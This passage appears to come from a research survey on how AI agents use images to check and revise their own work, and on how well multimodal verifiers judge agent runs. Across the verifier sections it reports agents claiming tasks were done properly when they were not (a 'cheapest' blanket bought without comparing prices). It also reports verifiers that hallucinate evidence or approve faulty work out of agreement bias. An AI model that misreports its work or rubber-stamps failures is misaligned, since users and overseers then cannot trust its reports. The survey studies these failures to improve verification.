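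*Seeing is Improving* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger comparison for text layout. The researchers trained VFLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, to place a given text on a background picture. VFLM writes the layout in SVG, a code format for drawings, looks at the rendered layout and revises it until it judges the result satisfactory. The researchers ran text-recognition software on the layouts and calculated an F-score, which falls when characters are missing or extra ones appear. The score rose from 0.907 for first drafts to 0.938 for final versions, and overlap between pieces of text fell by about 85%.

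But VFLM's first draft is a poor proxy for a single attempt, because its reinforcement learning rewarded only the final version. The researchers also trained a model on the same source data to produce the layout in one attempt, and it scored 0.924. VFLM's final version beat this model by 0.014, compared with 0.031 over its own first draft. Its lead was wider in placing text on smooth areas of the background, where it scored 11.9 against 17.1 (lower is better).

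Seeing the draft also did little for a model that had not learned to use it. Before reinforcement learning, VFLM could already follow the format of the loop, but its score rose only from 0.791 to 0.798 between the first draft and the final version.

### Charts

The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) credits MatPlotAgent with pioneering visual feedback for charts. *MatPlotAgent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 100 plotting tasks with and without visual feedback, a comparison that many later studies lack. In both versions, the model expanded the request into detailed steps and corrected its code from Python's error messages. In the full version, GPT-4V also looked at the draft chart and suggested changes. GPT-4V then scored the finished charts from 0 to 100 against reference charts, which it had not seen while giving advice.

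| Generator | Direct attempt | Agent without visual feedback | Agent with visual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.86 | 53.44 | 61.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.03 | 41.57 | 47.51 |

Visual feedback accounts for about 63% of each model's gain over a direct attempt, a much larger share than in RILA. The difference is plausible because a chart is judged by its appearance and these charts had no buttons to test.

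The share may be inflated, however, because GPT-4V both gave the advice and scored the charts. When Google's Gemini Pro Vision gave the advice instead, GPT-4 scored only 56.73, and the gain from visual feedback fell from 7.7 points to 3.3. Gemini's advice may have been worse, or GPT-4V may have given higher scores to charts that followed its own suggestions. A second benchmark gives some independent support, with GPT-4's accuracy on plotting tasks rising from 63.8% to 66.3% with the agent alone and to 70.5% with visual feedback.

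The full system did not help every model. CodeLlama-34B, an open coding model, scored 16.54 on its direct attempts and 14.18 with MatPlotAgent.

*Text2Vis* (Rahman, Laskar and colleagues, 2025), a successor, reports a larger gain, but from a weaker comparison. It asks models a question about a table of data and requires both a short answer and a chart. A critic comments on the answer, the code and the rendered chart, and the model then revises all three. This raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 26% to 42%. The baseline was a direct attempt, so the 16-point gain combines the effects of visual feedback, two kinds of text feedback and a second try. For example, the critic could use the table to correct a wrong average without looking at the chart.

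*Beyond Pixels* (2026) compares images with structured state. Its agents rebuild an interactive chart from a picture and then answer two-choice questions about it. Some agents have no tools; others can read the chart's specification, operate the chart, or do both. Reading the specification mainly improved the rebuilt charts, and agents that could do both answered the questions best. This fits the earlier argument for combining images with other evidence, since a specification contains exact values that a model could only estimate from pixels.

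### An inspection loop for generated images

*WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested inspection on images that came directly from an image generator, with no code to render. Each of its 320 tasks provides an instruction and one or more pictures, and requires a series of images showing what happens next, such as the stages of folding a towel. GPT-5.5 scored each series for completing the task, for plausible cause and effect, and for keeping objects and surroundings consistent.

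OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, guided by GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.8 without inspection. It scored 80.2 when the agent inspected and revised the images without coding tools. Seven of the eight categories improved, and physical simulation gained the most, at 16.6 points.

The score in the remaining category, Visual Cues, fell by 7.2 points, from 76.7 to 69.5. In these tasks, something in the picture indicates where or how the scene should change, because words may not be precise enough. The agent may have lost the exact position by passing some corrections to the image generator in words. But the same loop raised Google's Nano Banana Pro from 60.1 to 68.6 in this category, and from 61.2 to 72.5 overall, so inspection does not generally lower scores on such tasks. Chance may also have contributed. The categories average 40 tasks each, and at that size, three tasks going from a perfect score to zero would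 lower the category's score by 7.5 points.

In another version of the loop, the agent first built a simulation or other visual aid in code. This raised GPT-Image-2.5's overall score to 82.4 and limited the loss in Visual Cues to 2.2 points. In one run, the agent simulated folding a towel, found a wrong step in the generated series and gave the image generator a picture from the simulation as a guide, but the generator produced implausible towels. The agent eventually succeeded by working backwards from a picture of the folded towel.

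The two loops had the same generation budget, but the baseline had no rounds of inspection and revision. Extra attempts may therefore explain part of the 7.4-point gain from inspection, just as extra rounds explained much of RILA's gain.

### Drawing an answer to check it

All of these studies scored the finished work, and none counted false statements. *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, ICLR 2025) measured hallucination directly, in models that describe photographs. Its method, DeGF, relies on the idea that an accurate description should be enough to draw a similar picture.

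The model first describes a photograph, and the image generator Stable Diffusion then creates a new picture from that description. If the description mentions a dog that is not in the photograph, the new picture will probably contain a dog, and the two pictures will differ. On 1,000 images, the similarity of the two pictures had a correlation of −0.63 with the rate of invented objects, so hallucination tended to be higher when the pictures were less similar.

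Next, the model writes its answer again, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It scores every possible next token twice, once from the photograph, f(v), and once from the drawing, f(v′). DeGF measures how much the two resulting sets of probabilities differ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, d, which runs from 0 to 1, and combines the scores accordingly:

- if d is below 0.1, the new score is f(v) + 3f(v′)
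- if d is 0.1 or more, the new score is 2f(v) − f(v′)

When the two pictures lead to nearly the same prediction, the drawing reinforces it. When the predictions conflict, the method pushes the answer away from words the drawing makes likelier. Suppose "dog" scores 3 from the photograph and 5 from the drawing, while "bench" scores 2.5 and 1. From the photograph alone, the model would write "dog". The second formula gives "dog" 1 point and "bench" 4, so "bench" becomes the likelier word.

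In tests on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, DeGF reduced the share of captions with at least one invented object from 26.2% to 18.4% on 500 photographs. The captions also mentioned more of the real objects in the photographs (62.7%, up from 58.5%), so the drop did not come just from mentioning fewer objects. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present rose from 83.13% to 89.03%. On questions about absent objects that often occur alongside the visible ones, accuracy rose from 77.43% to 81.63%.

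Here too, part of the improvement is possible without the extra picture. M3ID, which compares the model's predictions with and without the photograph, reduced the share of captions with invented objects to 21.4%. The extra picture therefore accounts for about 3 points of the 7.8-point improvement. DeGF takes about four times as long as ordinary captioning.

Applying DeGF to an agent's report would also be less reliable than rendering the agent's code. A browser draws what the code specifies, but Stable Diffusion has to invent every detail that a description leaves out, so two accurate descriptions of the same page could produce quite different images.

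*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) uses a reduced version of DeGF as a baseline for a method that gives feedback on individual facts. This version subtracts the drawing's scores at every token, with a weight of 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, subtracting at every token raised the share of captions with invented objects from 18.4% to 21.0%, so the reduced version probably understates what DeGF can do.

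## How accurately models read images of their own work

A model can miss a fault in an image it receives. Shrinking a large image removes detail, and more can be lost when the model divides the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. For example, if the harness captures a web page of 1,280 by 8,000 pixels but the model accepts at most 1,600 pixels on the longer side, the image shrinks by a factor of five, and 15-pixel text becomes an unreadable 3 pixels high. On a shorter page that needs no shrinking, a button that sits one pixel too low may barely change the numbers for its square.

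Other errors have little to do with resolution. To count 24 bolt holes, the model has to keep track of which ones it has counted. To judge alignment, it has to compare positions that may be far apart. A flat image contains no depth, so the model has to infer it from shading and perspective. The model may also report what it expects instead of what the image shows. For example, it may report fins on a shark drawn without them, especially if it has just read code that was meant to draw them.

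### Finding one small change

In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models notice small changes in web pages. They changed one visual property of one element, such as the letter spacing of a heading, and rendered the page before and after at 1,280 by 800 pixels. They then asked thirteen models to list any differences in 3,900 such pairs and in 500 pairs of identical pages.

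Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding 40.7% of the changes. It found 60.5% of the easy changes and 22.7% of the hard ones, and no other model found more of the hard ones. A hard change in letter spacing is 6% of the font size, about one pixel per letter in 16-pixel text, which a person might miss too.

The kind of change affected whether models found it more than its size did. Neither the number of changed pixels nor a standard measure of overall image difference predicted which changes the models would find. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of the changes that moved whole rows of text, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the changes in wording. The best model found only 26.7% of the changes to colour gradients, and the median across the models for line height was 4.0%. Models seem to do best when a change affects something they can read or easily name.

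The identical pairs tested hallucination directly. GLM-4.6V-Flash reported a difference in 24.2% of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in only 0.4%.

When an agent checks its own work with one of the stronger models, missed faults are a larger problem than false alarms. Suppose half of all revised pages contain one small fault of this kind, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reports nothing whenever it misses the fault. It would pass 59.3% of the faulty pages and 98.4% of the good ones, so about 38% of the pages it passed would still be faulty. This calculation covers only misreading, and models also tend to approve faulty work for other reasons.

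*VDiff-Bench* (2026) includes a multiple-choice test in which one of the wrong options is that the two images are the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose this option on 1.6% of questions, GPT-5.4 on 5.2%, and the smaller models on 24.8% to 43.1%. For faint changes in colour, texture or noise, the rate exceeded 70% in several cases. The stronger models' low rates are compatible with DiffSpot because the other options indicate what to look for, and a model can reject "no difference" and still choose a wrong answer. An agent inspecting its own page usually has no such options.

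### Painting a picture stroke by stroke

An agent also has to turn what it sees into a correction. In *Paint What You See*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seeing and correcting together with EASEL, a benchmark in which an agent copies a picture by painting. At each step, the agent receives the reference picture and the current canvas and chooses one brush stroke, which the software paints before the next step. Thirteen numbers define the stroke: six for its curved path, four for its width and opacity at the two ends, and three for its colour. The 110 pictures range from simple shapes to natural scenes, on canvases 64 or 128 pixels wide, and the agent has between 32 and 128 strokes.

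The similarity between the canvas and the reference after t strokes is

S(t) = 0.5 × SSIM + 0.3 × (1 − RGB L1) + 0.2 × Edge IoU

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of the two images. RGB L1 is their average colour difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Edge IoU is the number of edge pixels the images share divided by the number that appear in either, so a perfect copy scores 1.

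| Canvas | Similarity | Edge IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Blank white | 0.446 | 0 |
| Filled with the reference's mean colour | 0.534 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 25 models | 0.535 | 0.053 |
| Specialised painting policy, similar stroke budget | 0.665 | 0.281 |
| Specialised painting policy, 250 steps | 0.715 | 0.563 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as a canvas filled with the mean colour, and 21 of the 25 models, including GPT-5.5 at 0.426, scored lower than a blank white canvas. The painting policy, a program trained only to paint, scored much higher under a similar stroke limit, so the brush and the stroke limit don't explain the models' low scores.

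These comparisons probably make the models look worse than they are, because the formula favours empty pictures. A flat colour scores nothing for edges but has no misplaced ones, while a recognisable apple painted a few pixels too far to the left can lose points on SSIM. Gemini's edges added only about 0.01 to its score, and it scored lower than the flat colour by about the same amount on the other two terms.

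The six closed models peaked within the first tenth of their strokes. Gemini and the two Claude models then levelled off, which Liu and colleagues call early saturation. Gemini averaged 0.532 halfway through and 0.535 at the end. GPT-5.5, GLM-5V-Turbo and Qwen3.5-plus kept changing the picture and made it worse. GPT-5.5's average fell from 0.499 for its best canvases to 0.426 for its final ones.

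The design of the test probably contributed to both patterns. In the copying task, the agent has no record of its earlier strokes and cannot undo a stroke or stop early. Five of the open models repeated exactly the same stroke 82% to 92% of the time. An opaque stroke painted over an identical one doesn't change the canvas, so the model receives the same input again and is likely to give the same answer. A good stopping rule could have prevented the decline after the peak, but it would not have helped with early saturation, since the painting policy's scores show that the models still had plenty to correct.

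EASEL can't fully distinguish misreading an image from painting badly. In five additional tasks, the brush has a fixed colour and width, and the agent can undo strokes, submit when it is ready and refer to its last three turns. Gemini scored 0.919 out of 1 for tracing a circle, and GPT-5.5 solved a simple maze after undoing 25 moves. No model got far in a harder maze, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on the circle because it kept drawing and undoing its strokes. Each task uses only one picture, so these results are examples more than measurements, but they show that some models can correct themselves from an image when the goal is simple and mistakes can be undone.

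Training on painting helped only a little. When Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 440,000 example strokes, its similarity score rose from 0.432 to 0.459.

### Faults that one view hides

In 3D work, even a model that reads an image perfectly can miss a fault. A front view shows width and height but not depth, so a bracket twice as deep as intended can look correct. If the camera moves to fit each object into the frame, a 10 mm cube and a 100 mm cube look the same from every side.

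Agents for computer-aided design (CAD), in which code defines the exact shape of a part, often use several views of their work. *CADDesigner* (2025) takes six views and has a model answer questions about them that are based on the user's request. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) uses 21, including six close-ups and three x-ray views that show how parts fit together inside.

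*Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs* (Alrashedy, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such images reduce geometric error. In its method, CADCodeVerify, GPT-4 writes CAD code from a description and then writes two to five yes-or-no questions about what the object should look like. It answers each question "Yes", "No" or "Unclear" from four pictures of the object taken at 90-degree intervals. Any answer other than "Yes" becomes feedback for revising the code.

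The researchers compared versions of this method on 100 objects, which they first scaled to the same size and aligned with the correct shapes. The table gives the median across objects of the average and largest distances between the two surfaces.

| Version | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.156 | 0.491 |
| Revised without images | 0.153 | 0.451 |
| Revised with images | 0.126 | 0.444 |

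Images account for 0.027 of the 0.030 improvement in average distance but only 0.007 of the 0.047 improvement in the largest distance, so they helped with the overall shape but did little to reduce the worst error. The scaling also hides mistakes in absolute size.

The paper describes removing the images from the step that revises the code, so GPT-4 may still have used them to answer its questions. If so, the test measures what the images added to written feedback already based on them. That would make the gain in average distance more impressive, especially since adding a screenshot to written feedback helped little in *Coding with Eyes*.

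GPT-4 often misread images of its own work. When Alrashedy and colleagues checked its answers for 50 objects, 64.6% were correct in the first round and 68.2% in the second. Feedback from exact measurements worked better than feedback from images. On the full set of 200 objects, the average distance from the correct object was 0.127 with CADCodeVerify, which uses image feedback, and 0.103 with feedback from geometry software that measured both the draft and the correct object. An agent in ordinary use wouldn't have the correct object to measure, but it could still compare its draft with the dimensions in the request.

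*CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system whose verifier receives three views of a part together with its exact dimensions, volume and number of faces. A part with a gap in its surface fails automatically, however good it looks. On 100 parts, the median overlap with the correct solid rose from 0.809 for a single attempt to 0.963 for the full system. The mean squared distance between surfaces fell from 28.37 to 0.74, although a few very bad parts can dominate this mean. Because the full system also had extra rounds and access to documentation, these figures can't show how much the images or the measurements contributed.

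In a 3D scene, a fixed set of cameras may miss an object behind a sofa. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (Yin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGA, an agent that can move the camera, hide objects and look up their properties in the graphics program. The paper compares VIGA with *BlenderAlchemy* (2024), which also revises scenes from rendered images but keeps no memory of earlier rounds. On tasks that required exploring the scene, GPT-4o's image error was 30.14 in a single attempt, 19.60 with BlenderAlchemy and 14.51 with VIGA. With a fixed camera and four candidate edits per step, BlenderAlchemy had a lower error than VIGA, 1.95 against 2.94. This fits the idea that moving the camera helps mainly when something is hidden, but the benchmark has only 27 tasks.

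Neither VIGA nor BlenderAlchemy tests geometric error with and without images. VIGA's image error compares pictures, in which a small object near the camera can look the same as a large one farther away. BlenderAlchemy includes tests with vision removed from parts of the system, but these involved editing surface materials and scored how well the image matched the user's text.

### Asking another model about the image

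Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent ask a separate multimodal model questions about images, an approach they call Vision-as-a-Tool. Their system, VHarness, has five tools, which outline the structure of an image, locate an element, describe a small region, check a statement against the image, and list the differences between two images. Gemini-3.8-Flash answered the questions in most of the tests.

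The comparison agents could already view, crop and measure images with Python, so any gain was beyond what those abilities provided. In one task, agents received four views of an object and wrote code to build it. The table gives each agent's average distance, over 100 objects, between the surface it built and the correct surface. These distances are on a different scale from CADSmith's.

| Agent | Own vision only | With VHarness |
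|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0094 | 0.0058 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0157 | 0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0339 | 0.0086 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.0056 | 0.0035 |

All four agents improved, some by a large margin. VHarness also let GLM-5.2, which can't read images, score 0.0092 on 50 of the objects, about as well as GPT-5.5 did with its own vision. Gains on flat drawings were often smaller. GPT-5.6-sol's edge-matching score rose only from 0.699 to 0.702.

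Much of the benefit came from having another model to ask. When GPT-5.6-sol could send Gemini free-form questions without the five tools, its error fell from 0.0157 to 0.0070, about 70% of the full improvement. But VHarness can help even without a second model. When GPT-6 Astra acted as both the agent and the tool on the drawing task, its edge score rose from 0.831 to 0.855. Its score without the tools was already higher than any other agent's score with them, so the tools still helped a model with stronger vision.

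A model may focus better when asked a narrow question about one region than when it looks over the whole image. The agents with tools may also have done more work, because Yang and colleagues did not give both versions the same fixed budget. On the 3D task, GPT-5.6-sol with VHarness kept improving its objects after the version without VHarness had stopped.

### Writing down the differences

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual comparison with a written one in *LiveWorkspace*. Their system describes the target page as a list of elements with their text, position, size, colour and grouping. It builds this list from a screenshot, using image-analysis software and the agent's judgement of which elements belong together. It then builds a similar list for the current page from the browser's data, matches the elements and reports each difference, such as a heading that is 24 pixels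 high but should be 32.

To test the value of this report, the researchers had GPT-5.2 repair the same first drafts in one round, using different kinds of feedback. The first drafts scored 91.2 out of 100 for fidelity.

| Feedback | Differences repaired | Fidelity after repair | New defects per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 34.0% | 91.6 | 14.6 |
| Descriptions of both pages | 11.8% | 90.0 | 2.4 |
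| Descriptions and a list of differences | 46.3% | 91.9 | 4.9 |
| The same, with places in the code | 53.8% | 93.1 | 5.1 |

The list of differences raised the repair rate from 11.8% to 46.3%, even though the two descriptions already contained nearly all the same information. GPT-5.2 evidently struggled to compare two long descriptions on its own. The screenshot is the fairer comparison for visual feedback. It produced a repair rate of 34.0% but also about three times as many new defects.

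The repair rate is biased towards the list because it counts the same kinds of differences that the list reports. On the separate fidelity score, the list beat the screenshot by only 0.3 points. Adding the relevant code locations raised the score by another 1.2 points. In full runs with the same number of model calls and the same budget limits, LiveWorkspace beat screenshot feedback by 1.8 points on one benchmark and 2.0 on another.

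Errors in the description of the target limit the method. Text matched exactly in 93.3% of cases and colour in 86.7%, but only 41.2% of element sizes were within the allowed tolerance. A wrong size in the description can lead the agent to change an element that was already right. GPT-5.2 scored 92.3 when it wrote pages from these descriptions alone and 97.1 when the descriptions were taken from the reference page's code.

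### Comparing pixels with ordinary software

DiffSpot also shows that ordinary software can easily detect changes that models miss. Before including a changed page, Zhang and colleagues compared its pixels with the original's and discarded the pair if nothing had changed within the chosen element, or if anything had changed outside it. Their software therefore registered all 3,900 changes, while the best model found 40.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers selected the pairs with that same check, and the models also had to describe each change. But the check does confirm that every change was present in the pixels.

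A pixel comparison shows where two images differ but not whether the difference matters. If one extra line of text pushes the rest of a page down, almost every pixel below it may change. Different fonts or smoothing can also change pixels without causing a noticeable fault. The comparison also requires an image of the intended result, which a user who asks for a shark without teeth hasn't supplied.

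It can still compare the drawing before and after an edit. For the shark, the comparison would show changes around the fins and none around the mouth, and a model could then examine both areas closely. Neither DiffSpot nor *VDiff-Bench* gave models a map of the changed pixels, so their scores don't show how much having one would help.

### When the agent receives the wrong image

A harness might return an old copy of a page, the wrong browser tab or a screenshot taken before the last edit. The image would look normal, and reading it more accurately might only make the agent more confident in a wrong conclusion.

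*Can an Agent Trust Its Own Zoom?* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in pathology. Agents examined very large scans of tissue slides by requesting magnified views of particular places. In one condition, the tool returned a view of a different place but labelled it as the one requested. The researchers counted how often an agent answered without questioning the view or requesting it again.

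They also tested a checker called ZoomTrace. It shrinks the magnified view to the scale of an overview image, finds the ten most similar areas and compares their details. It estimates where the view came from before it uses the label. To measure how far the best match stands out, it calculates

r = max(0, 1 − s_rival / s_best)

Here s_best is the score of the best match and s_rival is the highest score among matches that don't overlap it. If another area fits almost as well, r is close to zero. The checker withholds a view when its estimate and the label disagree and r is high enough. The table uses the setting that withheld the most wrong views, in which the threshold for r is zero and any disagreement is enough to withhold a view.

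| Agent | Wrong view unquestioned | With ZoomTrace | Correct answers, right views | Correct answers, wrong views | With ZoomTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 76.9% | 42.3% | 98.7% | 52.1% | 75.6% |
| Codex | 78.5% | 39.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 48.1% | 17.9% | 91.5% | 75.5% | 82.9% |

Claude Code's accuracy fell to about half when it received wrong views. Codex stayed as accurate, perhaps because it could find the answer elsewhere, but it accepted the wrong view without comment in nearly four out of five runs. A benchmark that scored only the answers would not have detected this. An agent that accepts a wrong view makes an error but does not invent anything, as with the false "Saved" message.

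The agents were unlikely to catch the error by looking at the images. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked seven multimodal models to identify where a view came from. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.555 and ZoomTrace scored 0.986 at telling correct labels from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even at this setting, wrong views reached the agents in about half of the runs. The improvement in DeepSeek's answers could be due to chance. At a setting that withheld fewer views, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 68.9%, below its result without a checker. The checker also worked poorly on a second collection of slides, where it often failed to find the true source.

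Screenshots of an agent's own work should be easier to trace because the harness takes them. It can store the page address, the time and the version of the code with each image, and reject any screenshot older than the latest edit.

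## Why models accept wrong results they can see

On a test shopping site, an agent had to buy the cheapest red blanket. It searched for "red blanket", put the first result in the cart and reported that it had added the cheapest one. A verifier then looked at the final screenshot and the list of actions. The verifier noted that the agent had not compared prices and called the agent's report misleading, but still marked the task as a success.

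*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate agreement bias, the tendency of multimodal models to approve faulty work by agents. The verifier had found the fault, so a sharper image would not have changed its verdict.

### Two rates instead of one

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful runs that it accepts. Its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of failed runs that it rejects. The rate of false acceptance is therefore 1 − TNR, and the rate of false rejection is 1 − TPR. If p is the share of runs that succeed, then

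accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

When the agent's success rate p is high, the verifier's true negative rate (TNR) hardly affects its accuracy. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, a verifier that accepts all the successes and half of the failures is 95% accurate, even though its TNR is only 50%.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a real case of this in a task without images. Fourteen language models checked written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a verifier with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, while one that approved every comment would be about 92.5% accurate.

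Obvious failures also make a verifier look more accurate. In a human audit for *MobileGym* (2026), a test platform for phone agents, Qwen3.6-Plus made no mistakes on 30 runs that had failed in obvious ways, but it was wrong on 10.2% of the other 118.

### Testing verifiers on 1,300 runs

Andrade and colleagues collected about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on copies of websites, and an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of them. OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks, and the agent UI-TARS-1.5 completed 22% of them. The benchmarks' scripts determined which runs had succeeded. The researchers first repaired the VisualWebArena scripts, which then matched human labels on 98% of a separate set of runs.

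The verifiers received the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning. If a task asked for an answer, they received that too, as part of the agent's last action. They labelled each run a success, a partial success or a failure, and only "success" counted as acceptance.

Across 14 model settings, all using models from 2025 or earlier, verifiers accepted 80% to 96% of successful attempts (the true positive rate, or TPR) and rejected 34% to 78% of failed ones (the true negative rate, or TNR). GPT-5 with extended thinking caught the most failures. The next table shows the VisualWebArena results when the researchers varied the method and kept Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier.

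| Method | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without written reasoning | 91% | 44% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 47% |
| The same, with only "success" and "failure" as labels | 90% | 36% |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 92% | 48% |
| Hand-written criteria for each type of task | 83% | 53% |
| Extended thinking | 90% | 55% |
| Extended thinking, majority of eight | 91% | 55% |
| Self-grounded verification, the paper's remedy | 84% | 71% |

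Step-by-step reasoning raised the TNR by only three points, since the model often used it to justify a wrong verdict. In one run, an agent was asked for the location of an item advertised on a classifieds site and answered immediately, without opening the listing. The verifier approved the answer on the grounds that it matched the location on the product page, but it had hallucinated this evidence, since no screenshot showed that page. The benchmark's script also passed the run because the answer happened to be right.

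Majority voting failed because it strengthens whichever verdict the model gives most often. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a single verdict was right 48% of the time, compared with 91% on successful runs. If a verifier had a 40% chance of judging a particular failed run correctly, the majority of nine independent verdicts would be right 27% of the time.

Changing the form of the question did not remove the bias either. The researchers tried 28 scoring templates with different scales, wording and label orders. The models gave high scores throughout and rarely chose "uncertain" when it was offered. When Gemini rated its confidence that a run was correct, 74% of the ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale. Recalibrating these ratings on 605 labelled runs raised the TNR only from 37% to 40%, because most good and bad runs had nearly the same score.

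Applying a threshold to the probability a model assigns to the word "yes" can work better than applying one to the confidence it states in words. *VLAW* (2026) used a model trained to judge videos of robots, and counted a run as successful only if the model's probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. False acceptances fell substantially, though this was checked on only 40 labelled runs.

### How many accepted runs are failures

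Someone who relies on a verifier mostly needs to know how much of the accepted work is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the probability that a piece of work is both wrong and accepted as Pr(W) × Pr(V | W), where W means wrong and V means accepted. In the notation used here, that is (1 − p)(1 − TNR). Dividing it by the share of all runs that the verifier accepts gives

share of accepted runs that failed = (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)]

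In 1,000 VisualWebArena runs with 470 successes and 530 failures, the verifier, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 47%, would accept 423 successes and 281 failures, so about 40% of the accepted runs would be failures. With the remedy's rates of 84% and 71%, it would accept 395 successes and 154 failures, reducing the share of failures among accepted runs to about 28%.

The result also depends on the agent, because a verifier with good rates can still accept mostly failed runs if the agent usually fails. On OSWorld the same verifier caught more failures, accepting 97% of successful runs and rejecting 63% of failed ones. But only 22% of the runs there succeeded, so about 57% of the accepted runs were failures. The remedy, which accepts 92% of successful runs and rejects 81% of failed ones, reduces this to about 42%.

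### Describing success before judging

An ordinary verifier gives a verdict r = M(q, τ), where M is the model, q is the task and τ is the full record of the run. Self-grounded verification splits the job into two calls to the model:

1. k = M(q, s₀)
2. r = M(q, τ, k)

In the first call, the model receives only the task and the opening screenshot, s₀, and writes a description, k, of how people normally do such a task. In the second call, it judges the run with that description in its context.

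One task was to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. The agent searched, put the first result in the cart and stopped. The ordinary verifier approved the run. In the two-step version, the model first wrote that a shopper would sort the results by price, check the packaging and go through the checkout. It then rated the run only a partial success because the agent had not sorted by price or checked the packaging.

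Describing what success looks like helps a model catch failures mainly when it writes the description in a separate call from the verdict. A model that has already seen the run tends to describe success in a way that fits the run. Gemini caught 47% of failures without a description and 49% when it wrote the description and the verdict in one response, with the whole run in view. Splitting the same instructions into two calls raised this to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71%.

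Even a description written by a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave a TNR of 69%. Combining descriptions from three model families gave 76%, with a TPR of 82%. The ordinary verifier's TNR stayed at 44% when it could search the web, so outside information alone was not enough. Self-grounded verification also beat the hand-written criteria, but that comparison is less fair because the verifier with those criteria received only the last screenshot.

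*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) measured fabricated claims directly and found a similar effect. Asking a model whether a video frame supported a claim failed completely, which the paper attributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what it is told. In a better method, one model captioned the frame without seeing the claim, and a small classifier then compared the caption with the claim. This method caught most of the fabricated claims on questions with false premises and did not flag true claims. In both remedies, the model describes what it sees before it is shown anything it might agree with.

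### Verifiers from 2026

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models as verifiers on 1,019 runs from websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. A run counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the environment, even if the answer was correct, so the classifieds run above would have failed. The models received the last five screenshots of each run, along with the agent's reasoning and actions.

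The researchers also selected a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. About 70% of the runs in this set were failures.

| Verifier | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | TPR, hard set | TNR, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
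| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 54.9% | 97.7% | 2.5% |

On ordinary runs, the strongest models show little of the bias toward accepting. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one across all 27 verifiers, and by about two to one among the strongest, partly because the set contains more failures than successes. Claude Opus 4.8 had similar rates of both errors, wrongly accepting 11.1% of failures and wrongly rejecting 8.9% of successes.

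On the hard set, about half of the runs that Opus 4.8 accepted were failures. Its accuracy was 69.7%, the same as a verifier would get by rejecting every run. These runs had also confused people, so the figures apply only to failures that look like finished work. Such failures matter most in a report to a user, because the user is also unlikely to notice them.

Leniency is not universal, as Claude Haiku 4.5 shows. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, examined phone runs that at least four out of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the verifier, 71 of 78 such errors were false acceptances, and the model often overlooked a condition in the task or accepted half-finished work. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 were false rejections. That model often relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had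 completed the task earlier. (In the TikZ experiments by Reux and colleagues, the verifiers were lenient.)

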